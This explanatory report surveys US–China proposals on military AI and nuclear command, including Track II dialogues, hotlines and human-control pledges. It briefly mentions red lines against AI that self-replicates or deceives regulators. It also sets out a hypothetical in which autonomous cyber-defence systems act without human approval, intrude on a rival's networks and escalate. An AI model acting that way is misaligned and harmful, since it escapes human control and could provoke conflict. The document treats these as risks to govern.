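# Military AI and Nuclear Command in US–China Lists of AI Cooperation Areas

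## Nuclear command, military AI and the lists that name areas for cooperation

The United States and China lead in artificial intelligence, and both have nuclear weapons. In recent years, officials, security experts and AI scientists from the two countries have published lists of AI risks on which the countries could cooperate, or at least talk. Some lists propose hotlines, shared definitions and prohibitions, while others describe research that laboratories in both countries could pursue.

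The lists barely overlap on military matters, though their authors often worry about the same technology. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025), by Sisson and three colleagues, proposes a way to rank the military crises that AI could cause. One of those colleagues, the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl, added measures for the US and Chinese governments to consider, including advance notice of military exercises that use AI and a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has main sections on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them and preparing society for failures, but none on armed forces.

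The two groups overlap. Chris Meserole, whom China Daily describes as a founding member of the security dialogue to which Sisson and Kahl belong, also sits on the steering committee of the Singapore document. Some public appeals that AI scientists have signed do name nuclear command.

### From sensor to launch

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and transmits the order. In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) cite estimates that the United States has more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, all supporting a decision that only the president can make. Many of these systems date from the Cold War, and the Pentagon is now modernizing them, so whether to add AI is a practical question.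 China's arrangements are simpler and include less old hardware, so Saltini and colleagues think China can add new technology quickly. Much about both countries' systems is secret, but the outline of the American sequence from detection to order is public.

To warn of a missile attack, satellites detect the heat of rocket motors, ground radars track rising objects, and aircraft cover the gaps. AI can help distinguish missiles from other moving objects and sources of heat. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or flag a malfunctioning sensor. Such systems can raise an alarm when there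 is no attack (a false positive) or miss a real attack (a false negative). *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in 2025, links greater reliance on AI to both kinds of error. No state has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so developers have to train such software on data from tests, simulations and space launches.

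Officers then assess whether the signal means an attack. Software raises an alert when the readings pass a preset threshold. In the American system, at least two independent kinds of sensor must detect the threat first. The alert goes to command centers, where senior officers check it against other sources. AI could combine the satellite and radar data faster than people can and filter out more false alarms. It could also weaken the two-sensor rule, because a single fault in a model that processes both streams might produce what looks like independent confirmation.

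*The Algorithm and the Bomb*, by Nazir and Imtiaz, recounts a case in which human doubt mattered. On the night of 26 September 1983, the Soviet warning system reported five American missiles to Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who correctly judged the alarm to be false. Agahi worries that AI may detect a launch correctly but lack the political and military context needed to tell whether it is a threat.

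If the warning passes these checks, the leader receives advice. Command centers already use software that lays out options and their consequences under time pressure. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to also recommend courses of action within moments and re-rank possible targets as intelligence arrives. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, retired US lieutenant general Shanahan (2025) warns that automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, grows stronger under stress, ambiguity and lack of time and could magnify unnoticed errors. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI can overload decision-makers with information and speed up a spiral of escalation.

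Agahi cites a precedent from conventional war. During the US–Israeli war with Iran in 2026, the US military used AI to analyze intelligence and identify targets, and on 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people. Agahi presents the strike as a warning against acting on machine assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. The strike is only an analogy for nuclear command, since a nuclear decision would involve more people and more checks, though possibly in far less time.

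The time available for a decision depends on the crisis. A leader who means to launch before incoming missiles land may have minutes, while in other cases, Shanahan notes, deliberation could last days or weeks. Faster analysis might give a leader more time to decide, but it might equally lead commanders to expect a faster answer or push a rival to hurry. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025) warned that American interest in AI rested on untested assumptions about decision time and stability.

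A person makes the decision to use nuclear weapons, and nearly all official promises about AI and nuclear weapons concern this step. AI affects the decision indirectly, by shaping what the leader already believes about events. An adversary could also distort those beliefs, for instance with fabricated audio or video of political and military leaders.

Once the leader has decided, software composes an authenticated message and communications networks carry it to the forces. AI could route messages around jammed or damaged links faster than any human operator could. The same networks are a target for cyberattack, and Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026), by Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, offers proposals on that danger. An autonomous system could malfunction or exceed its instructions and interfere with another country's nuclear command network.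 According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), that country's government might then have minutes to judge whether its rival had ordered an attack. Many of these networks also serve conventional forces, so even an intrusion with no nuclear purpose could look like the start of a nuclear strike.

The crews of missiles, submarines and bombers authenticate the order and execute it, or stop if a later order tells them to. Public discussion of AI in nuclear command usually starts with a machine that launches without a human order, according to Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. Governments have found that scenario easy to disavow, though they have not formally committed to renouncing it. Shanahan argues that AI could also create a danger outside this sequence. If it could reliably find a rival's submarines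 and mobile launchers, the rival would lose confidence that its weapons could survive a first strike and would have more reason to fire early.

### Launch authority and decision support

Launch authority is the power to order the use of nuclear weapons. Decision support is software that gathers, ranks or interprets information for the person who holds that power. A state can reserve launch authority for humans and still let software determine most of what that person sees and has time to consider.

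In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, distinguishes this commitment on launch authority from the use of AI inside nuclear command systems, which the commitment did not address. The gap matters because AI is likely to be used in those systems first. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), expects its initial use to be in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools.

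France and the United Kingdom, like the United States and China, have promised human control over the final decision to launch, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The European Leadership Network (2025) found that the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, these four and Russia, appear to agree implicitly on the principle, and that all five are considering AI to assist the humans who decide. It is doubtful that they all mean the same thing by human control. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), a study of the same five states, left open how far their ideas of a "human in the loop" coincide.

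Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, replying to Sisson, observes that in many systems with a nominal human controller, the controller's role has shrunk to formal approval, with little real opportunity to intervene. "Meaningful" human control requires that the person have the time, information and authority to decide otherwise.

Accounts differ on how far AI has already entered nuclear command. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command systems. Two months earlier, Saltini and colleagues had judged that the United States was highly likely to be doing so already, citing General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who called AI central to modernizing these systems. A year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* treated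 integration as a fact and the safeguards as missing. Secrecy explains some of the disagreement. Some also comes from differences over which systems count as nuclear command. Shanahan considers AI almost certain to enter the neighboring intelligence and conventional systems, from which it could influence nuclear decisions without the leader's knowledge.

Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), he suggests that the two countries break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps, look for the risk at each one, and then agree on red lines, which are uses of AI that both would forbid.

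### Military AI, autonomous weapons and nuclear command

Cooperation lists often fail to separate three subjects. Military AI is the broadest and covers any use of AI by armed forces. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) lists applications including intelligence analysis, targeting recommendations, command and control, and routine office work. The term even covers an army's use of a language model to schedule truck repairs, which probably gives Washington and Beijing nothing to negotiate.

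An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade, but they still disagreed about the definition in 2025, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. The United States, China, Russia and Israel insisted on the qualifier "lethal," while most states wanted to drop it because it might create a loophole for weapons that injure people or damage objects. India, Japan and Singapore preferred to count only weapons that also identify possible targets on their own. The definition would determine which weapons a future agreement covers. An autonomous weapon does not have to use AI. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) treats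 lethal autonomous weapons that do use AI as a subset with its own risks, such as poor reliability in unfamiliar environments.

Nuclear command partly overlaps with both military AI and autonomous weapons. Missile-warning software that uses machine learning is military AI but not a weapon, because it does not engage targets, so a treaty against autonomous weapons could leave it untouched. A drone that picks its own targets may have no connection with nuclear command, though it could start a conflict that escalates to nuclear use. A promise of human control over nuclear launch would not restrict such a drone. Sun also points out that the same missiles, bombers and satellite links often serve nuclear and conventional missions, which can make technical separation of the two impractical.

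### Who writes the lists

Diplomats call talks between governments Track I and unofficial talks between experts Track II. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part, defends the format in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast. He argues that experts can explore where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability," and that, unlike serving officials, they have time for hundred-hour discussions and fifty-page studies. The dialogue produces proposals that officials may adopt or ignore. In 2024 the two teams also compiled parallel glossaries so that each side could tell what the other meant by a term. Brookings published the American one as *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*.

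Track II dialogues are not always about security. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of a dialogue on the digital economy, in which former officials, academics and people from industry discussed semiconductors, AI and mobile networks.

Scientists also meet unofficially. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) classes the International Dialogues on AI Safety as Track II. Researchers from China and the West draft joint statements there, which address AI developers and research funders as much as diplomats. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) includes a 2023 call for leading developers to spend at least one-third of their AI research budgets on safety. A later statement, from Beijing in 2024, set red lines against AI that copies itself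 autonomously or deceives regulators.

The Singapore documents have a narrower purpose. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) divided AI safety research into three areas: building trustworthy systems, evaluating their risks, and monitoring them after deployment. Its 2026 successor says it is "not a policy document," but expresses the hope that it will guide research funding, standards and international coordination. Both editions look for areas of mutual interest, which the 2026 edition describes as work that benefits every party with little or no competitive disadvantage. The 2025 edition builds on the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 33 governments.

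Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 documents from US and Chinese governments and companies and recommended dialogue on topics where the documents agreed, such as transparency and reliability.

Governments publish the shortest lists, and only their lists commit a state to anything. These commitments are usually political rather than legal. The lists appear in joint statements and in readouts, the summaries that each side issues after a meeting. In September 2026, the US and China announced an AI dialogue and incident channel. Lonergan classes both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make a rival's conduct easier to understand without limiting its forces.

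The main documents compare as follows.

| Document | Date | Authors | Military AI | Autonomous weapons | Nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, first two statements | 2023 and 2024 | Chinese and Western scientists | No | No | No |
| Biden–Xi statement | November 2024 | The two presidents | Yes | No | Yes, the decision to use |
| International AI Safety Report | 2025 | Experts under Bengio | Not a risk category | Not a risk category | Not a risk category |
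| *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | 2025 | Scientists at a Singapore conference | Not a research area | Not a research area | Not a research area |
| Sisson, proposals on military crises | 2025 | Sisson, Kahl, Sun and Xiao Qian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Xiao and colleagues | June 2026 | Tsinghua researchers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | July 2026 | More than 100 contributors | No section | No section | No section |
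| Brookings, proposals on human control | September 2026 | Sisson and Jiang | Yes | Autonomous cyberattacks | Yes |

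## The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and its proposals on military AI

The dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began with a day-long meeting in Beijing in October 2019. The group met again in Munich in February 2020 and, because of the pandemic, online that October. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation helped organize the series. Its leaders included Fu Ying, CISS's chairperson and a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, and John Allen, then president of Brookings and a retired Marine general who had commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan. The participants kept the discussions confidential until December 2020, when Fu and Allen (2020) each described them in an essay in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*.

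The dialogue had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao and colleagues. The American participants have included Sisson, Kahl and Edelman. The Chinese participants include Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao of CISS and Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University. Most of their discussions stay private, but they have published glossaries, a paper on military crises with replies from both delegations, and policy proposals. Some also speak in public. For example, Kahl, Dong Ting of CISS and the political scientist Lu Chuanying joined Minderoo's founder, Andrew Forrest, in the Brookings webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025).

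Allen stressed in 2020 that the points of agreement were the experts' own and did not necessarily reflect the view of either government. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, the dialogue helped inform official discussions. Such influence is hard to trace, and an earlier unofficial effort seems to have had little. In 2021 a Shanghai institute and the Carnegie Endowment published a joint report on cyber threats to nuclear command. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, recalls that Track II participants asked both governments to attend to the danger, but that their points never became part of US–China policy.

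### The first three rounds

The early meetings were mainly about weapons and targets. Fu thought a worldwide ban on weapons that find and kill people on their own was unlikely, since negotiations would drag on while militarization was "all but inevitable." The participants therefore looked for limits on use. They asked whether some targets or regions should be off-limits to AI-enabled weapons, and how human oversight and proportionality, the legal principle that force must not be excessive, could prevent unintended escalation. They also discussed which data armed forces should not use to train weapons, and how the two countries should build international norms.

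The teams agreed on the general principles that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight or control, and that their developers and operators should be responsible for ensuring this. They also worried that machine-learning systems fail in ways people neither expect nor understand, so they called for more testing and for research into AI whose reasoning people can follow.

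The Chinese team's more specific idea was to grade weapons by autonomy. Fu lists five levels: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. With a shared scale, the two countries could set a required human role for each level. But Fu does not define the boundaries between levels, and negotiators would probably spend most of their time on them.

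Neither essay mentions nuclear command, and Allen refers to nuclear weapons only in a comparison with the Cold War arms race. One question from 2020, whether countries should agree not to corrupt each other's training data, later came up again in a nuclear setting. Fu feared that contaminated data could make a system produce false reconnaissance and lead commanders to move forces by mistake. In 2026 Jiang proposed a commitment not to attack the AI in nuclear command this way.

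Allen also argued that timing mattered. Serious debate about norms for cyberspace had started only after people had built and exploited a global network, whereas most AI-enabled weapons were still immature in 2020. He expected armed forces to resist giving up AI once they had written it into their plans. That early period has largely passed. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian of Peking University describes AI as already widespread in both countries' weapons and support systems at the tactical level.

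### Parallel glossaries

The two teams wrote parallel glossaries, which let them avoid negotiating common definitions first. Brookings has extended the American glossary since 2024, adding nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. Its compilers borrowed from US government documents where they could, but do not present any definition as official.

The glossary gives three conditions for meaningful human control. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure the action is lawful. The weapon's design and testing and the operators' training must give people effective control over it. These conditions suit an officer who supervises a drone but are harder to apply to a president who receives a missile warning, because the president operates no weapon and may be unable to check the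 data behind the warning. The Pentagon's rule for autonomous weapons, which the glossary also quotes, uses a different phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

In other entries, the American experts call a risk catastrophic if the event would do lasting harm to at least a fifth of a country's people, or would leave at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. By that standard, the destruction of one large American or Chinese city would not be catastrophic. They define escalation as unintentional when a state, without intending or foreseeing it, crosses a line that another party considers significant. During a crisis, the other side can only guess what the state intended.

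### A model of an AI-powered crisis

Sisson took up the problem of intention in the 2025 paper on military crises, dividing a crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. A crisis may start with a technical failure, such as an ordinary software error, an error in the model that nobody can locate, or a natural distortion of a signal. It may also start when a government disrupts or destroys a rival's systems, or when someone does so by accident or without authority. The rival sees only a military platform's action and its effect, and has to choose a response without knowing the cause. If AI-enabled systems also carry out the response, something can fail at that stage too.

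Sisson wanted the two governments to agree on how to decide which of these dangers to tackle first. The usual method is to multiply an event's probability by its seriousness, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probability of an AI-powered crisis. Governments could instead count the scenarios they can foresee for each type of system, though they would miss some. Or they could start with the technologies closest to deployment, but this would depend on forecasts of technical progress. She found no reason to trust one method over the others. Sun preferred a mixture, in which governments would prioritize mature technologies and keep monitoring the rest, because an "immature" technology might suddenly enter use.

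Kahl agreed that the ranking was useful but doubted that either country could verify a promise about military AI. Arms control is hardest when inspectors cannot tell military from civilian technology, and he argued that AI poses this problem in two ways. Military and civilian networks may contain the same cyber tool, and a drone with AI software looks much like one without it. An inspection thorough enough to tell the difference could expose secrets.

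For this reason Kahl looked for "no-regrets" measures that would help even without verification. Besides the notifications of exercises and the nuclear-command pledge, he suggested that the two countries jointly classify AI incidents and exchange their principles for testing military AI, though not the code. He also proposed requiring human authorization for any use of weapons when their ships or aircraft meet in peacetime. He wanted agreed ways to authenticate voices and texts on official channels, so that nobody could fake a message from the other government during a crisis.

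Xiao Qian's response started instead from the security dilemma, in which a state that arms for its own safety makes its rivals feel less safe, so they arm too. In her view, the competition over AI already has many features of this dilemma, and US export controls and investment restrictions have deepened it. She therefore put rebuilding basic trust first and treated Sisson's ranking exercise as one way to begin.

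### The proposals of September 2026

Sisson and Jiang published their recommendations in September 2026, shortly before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. Brookings presents them as a US and a Chinese perspective, so they are not a joint program, although they overlap.

In her main proposal, according to AsiaOne, Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. She wants to prevent attacks that no government ordered, including those by a system that an intruder has taken over. A government could obey this rule and still attack, as long as a person gave the order. The rule might also give the victim of a malfunction more reason to think it was deliberate, if both countries believed that every attack on nuclear command required a human order.

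Jiang proposes explicit red lines that would bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. The first would turn the affirmation that Biden and Xi made in 2024 into a prohibition. He also wants protection for critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare. Military and civilian targets belong together because an attack on a power grid could cut off a command center as well as a hospital.

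His third proposal is a shared definition of meaningful human control. Without one, he warns, the two countries could use identical words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. For example, one government might consider it enough for an officer to have ten seconds to veto a machine's recommendation, while the other might require the officer to examine the evidence behind it. Each could truthfully promise human control without the other knowing what it meant. The parallel glossaries can reveal this difference, but the two governments would still have to agree on a definition to resolve it.

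Finally, Jiang proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. If one country's AI system did something unexpected, its government could call to explain that the action was a mistake, that nobody had approved it, or that officials were still finding out what had happened. The call would need to come before the other government concluded that the action was deliberate.

Four months earlier, in the policy brief, Jiang had gone further on several points. He wanted the two leaders to reaffirm human control over nuclear weapons, to keep both machines and unauthorized people from deciding to use them. He urged both sides to explore a commitment not to launch any cyberattack, including data corruption, on the AI systems in each other's nuclear command. Since those networks are scattered and include civilian and dual-use equipment, the two countries would also have to work out which parts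 not to attack.

In the same brief, Jiang proposed stopping unmanned platforms from carrying nuclear weapons, in stages. China and the United States would first keep such systems out of disputed areas, including the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea, then consult other countries, and eventually discuss a treaty. For accidents involving unmanned equipment or satellites, he suggested procedures like those the International Civil Aviation Organization uses to investigate air accidents. He also recommended joint films and television about AI and nuclear weapons, because he said China has few.

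Neither government has publicly endorsed the September proposals. If they did want to negotiate, they would do so with responsibility for AI organized differently. In China, AI is a formal responsibility of the Foreign Ministry's arms-control department, which also handles nuclear weapons, while Washington divides responsibility among the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon, according to AsiaOne.

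### How automated defenses could escalate

Jiang argues for the hotline using a scenario in which neither country means to attack. Software that defends one country's military networks detects suspicious activity, which might come from the rival, from criminals or from a harmless fault. The software responds at once, without human approval. If it only blocks traffic inside its own network, the incident may end there. If it enters a foreign network to disable the apparent source, the other country sees an intrusion.

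That country may also rely on automated defenses, which could respond with an intrusion of their own. Each side's systems could then detect the other's response as further hostile conduct and respond again. By the time officers on either side ask what started the exchange, their systems may already have damaged something important, perhaps part of a network that nuclear forces use. The American glossary calls this an "out of control AI-powered military crisis." The term covers technical chain reactions that governments cannot stop quickly, and situations in which they can no longer tell which of their own actions will escalate or whether the other side's escalation is intentional.

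Sisson's rule could break the chain at the point where one country's software first enters the other's network, but only if both governments count that step as an attack. Each would be tempted to call its own countermeasures defensive and leave them automatic, because a defense that waits for approval may act too late. The definition of an attack therefore matters as much as the definition of human control. A hotline would help only after the exchange had begun, by giving people a reason to pause before making decisions of their own.

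The scenario is hypothetical, with no known real case. Jiang writes that scholars know little about how far armed forces have applied AI, and he calls for more unclassified technical analysis of how AI connects space, cyber and nuclear systems. Without such analysis, outsiders cannot say how likely the sequence is or at which step existing safeguards would stop it.

### Where the American and Chinese authors differ

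Nationality explains only part of the disagreement over attacks on nuclear command. Sisson would require a human order for such attacks. Kahl, also an American, proposed that neither side use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command, even with a human order. Jiang's May 2026 brief would protect the AI inside nuclear command systems from any cyberattack, including one by human hackers working without AI.

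The choice among these versions would affect the American "left-of-launch" strategy, which aims to disable an enemy's missiles before they fire, including by cutting off their command systems through cyber operations. Jiang describes Chinese concern about it. Sisson's rule would allow the United States to keep the strategy, while Jiang's commitment would require it to give up at least the part that targets AI.

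The national divide is clearer over nuclear policy. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, while the United States has made no such promise. Jiang reports that some Chinese experts think no first use makes nuclear command simpler and reduces time pressure. If a state will only retaliate and its weapons can survive an attack, it can wait to find out whether an alarm is real, so it has less need for machines that speed up the decision. Qi also thinks mutual no-first-use would help keep deterrence stable. Neither Sisson nor Kahl raised the subject in the 2025 exchange.

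The Chinese authors also tend to trace the danger to the political relationship. According to Jiang, Beijing's view is that the "unilateralism of specific countries" worsens security threats more than the technology does. His own examples include the Starlink satellite network and the American missile-defense project Golden Dome. The Chinese authors also put more weight on the United Nations, while Kahl's list consists of bilateral steps. In Fudan Development Institute's *江天骄解读Anthropic与人工智能军事应用风险及其治理*, Jiang called for early agreement on red lines for military AI within the UN framework.

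The Chinese participants also disagree with one another. Jiang wants AI and nuclear weapons to become a priority in US–China relations. Sun, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, argues that secrecy, mistrust and the difficulty of verification leave little room for concrete nuclear measures soon. On military questions, he would develop the principles the two countries already agree on and avoid rushing into substantive talks. He sees considerably more room for cooperation outside the military field.

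### The hotline and the unanswered calls

The United States and China already have hotlines. They agreed on a presidential telephone link in 1998 and a defense link in 2008, to which they later added video, and they opened another line for cybercrime in 2016. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, argue that Beijing rarely uses such links when a crisis comes. Their evidence covers several kinds of channel, including an ambassador's telephone call and radio messages between ships:

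| Year | Incident | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin refused Bill Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | Collision of a US Navy aircraft and a Chinese fighter | The foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2016 | Chinese seizure of a US underwater drone | The Chinese ship acknowledged radio messages, then ignored them |
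| 2020 | Chinese fear of an American attack before the US election | The top US general reached his counterpart and reassured him |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | The US defense secretary and top general could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | US destruction of a Chinese balloon | The Chinese defense minister refused the defense secretary's call |

Their explanation is partly that Chinese officials below the top have little authority to decide anything in a crisis, and that a junior officer who talks to a foreign government risks being accused of foreign influence. Officials therefore wait until the leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. Pacific Forum (2022) likewise says that senior officers cannot speak to foreign militaries in a crisis until civilian party leaders have approved their talking points, and doubts that another "red phone" would speed this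 up.

Freeman and McFarland also think Beijing has reasons to stay silent. Chinese leaders suspect that hotlines encourage the United States to operate close to China by making risky behavior seem safer. Chinese strategists have also written about crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick explanation could waste.

The objection is strong for AI incidents, because Jiang's hotline has to work within minutes and the Chinese system may need days to respond. The incident line that US officials announced before the September summit, discussed in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026), faces the same difficulty.

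The 2020 call suggests that the outcome may depend on which side is afraid. Freeman and McFarland point out that Chinese leaders then thought American military action might be imminent and seemed to welcome an explanation. Chinese leaders might react similarly if an American AI system intruded on their networks and Washington called to say it had malfunctioned. An incident caused by a Chinese system would be harder to handle, because Washington would be waiting for an explanation from officers who have no permission to give one.

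A different design could ease this problem. Freeman and McFarland relay risk expert Christian Ruhl's suggestion of a text-only hotline that lets the recipient acknowledge a message without sending a formal reply. A junior official could confirm receipt without committing the government to anything. The first link between Washington and Moscow also used text, sent by telegraph, to give each side time to read and think. Jiang's brief recommends a new hotline for extreme situations such as a nuclear strike or the paralysis of power and communications networks. It gives the example of CATALINK, an Institute for Security and Technology project to build a communications system that keeps working in a conflict.

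Qi wants the two sides to use the channel only to establish whether an anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading," and to leave blame for later. They would exchange a short list of facts: when the incident happened, which sector it affected, how confident each side is about the source, whether there are signs of deception, and what each has done to contain it. Party leaders could approve the format of this list in advance, which might spare officers the wait for talking points, although Qi does not make that claim.

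None of these designs makes the message believable. A government that had attacked on purpose would also call the attack an accident, and trust on cyber matters is very low. American officials accuse China of a series of hacking campaigns, while China's Ministry of State Security said in October 2025 that it had evidence of long-running American attacks on the country's national time service. A hotline that carried only assurances would probably fail when both sides most needed it. Technical details would help somewhat, because the victim could compare them with its own records.

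Freeman and McFarland propose keeping the hotlines for routine contact and for repairing relations after a crisis, and finding other channels that Beijing is less likely to suspend. They suggest regular low-profile meetings between designated officials, like those the two governments held from the 1950s, when neither recognized the other. They also favor unofficial (Track II) talks. In 2020, participants in such talks told the Pentagon about China's fears, which helped bring about the one successful call in the table.

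### Other proposals from security experts

The idea of an emergency channel has support from people other than those who wrote the dialogue's proposals. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI*, Hass and Chan discuss a version with formal and informal links, which the two governments could use to clarify who was responsible for an incident and perhaps coordinate their response.

Analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, have long made similar arguments. Soon after the balloon incident, CNAS (2023) called on the two countries to move beyond unilateral statements and develop shared confidence-building measures for military AI. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in 2026, CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) recommended measures to prevent accidents without putting unrealistic limits on military innovation. Like Kahl, its analysts seek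 steps that would not reduce either side's military strength. Jiang's ban on nuclear-armed drones would be more demanding, since both countries would have to give up a type of weapon.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), writing for Brookings in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, reject the comparison with arms control. They want the official talks to remain a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiations. The agenda would be limited to shared technical problems such as cybersecurity, the misuse of AI to make weapons, and unreliable systems. Such talks could start quickly but would leave out the red lines that Jiang considers essential.

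Some of the advice from Tsinghua is closer to this approach than to Jiang's. An article from Tsinghua CISS on the renewed official dialogue uses categories from the International AI Safety Report. It calls misuse by nonstate actors perhaps the most promising area for cooperation and suggests starting with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse.

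## The Biden–Xi statement of November 2024 on nuclear decisions

Jiang's proposed red line against launch decisions by AI builds on a sentence that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed in Lima on 16 November 2024. In January 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by the US Congress, had similarly recommended that nuclear-armed states declare that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. It also advised the United States to hold separate discussions with Russia and China about AI and crisis stability.

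The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* describes the declarations that followed. In June 2022 Britain promised to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems." A few weeks later Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), to a conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In it, they committed to maintaining human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use.

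As Shanahan points out, the joint paper does not mention AI, but its wording is broad. "Informing" a decision includes at least some of the work of sensors, analysts and advisers, and "executing" it includes transmitting the order. The Biden administration repeated this wording in its Nuclear Posture Review that October and extended it to decisions to stop using nuclear weapons.

Other governments found the broad wording harder to accept. In February 2023 the State Department included it in the first version of a Political Declaration on military AI, a set of voluntary norms open to any country, but had removed it by November. Bonnie Jenkins, the department's senior arms-control official, said that many countries welcomed the passage, but that the subject needed much more discussion and Washington did not want it to become "a stumbling block." She did not name the countries that had objected.

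By then 45 other states had endorsed the declaration, but China had not. The Carnegie Endowment scholar Tong Zhao said in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023) that China often refuses to endorse "responsible" military practices because it considers the word politically charged and imprecise.

### From Woodside to Geneva

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. They did not renounce AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, or in the control of nuclear warheads, although Patrick, Magnier and Wang, citing two sources in *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, had reported shortly before the meeting that the presidents would. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) contains one sentence on AI, in which the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of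 advanced systems through government talks. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called this "a modest deliverable" and found the Chinese version even vaguer.

At separate talks on nuclear weapons that month, American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of missile launches, set up a crisis hotline and take steps to avoid incidents in space. Jenkins told the Senate the following May that China had given no substantive answer and had declined to meet again (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024, *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*).

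Washington also asked for a declaration. On 2 May 2024, Paul Dean of the State Department invited China and Russia to match what the United States, Britain and France had promised. Dean described that promise more narrowly than the 2022 paper had. Fox News' *State Department wants China, Russia to declare AI won't control nuclear weapons* quotes him mentioning only that a human makes the decision on nuclear use, not the actions that inform and execute it. China eventually accepted a sentence close to Dean's version.

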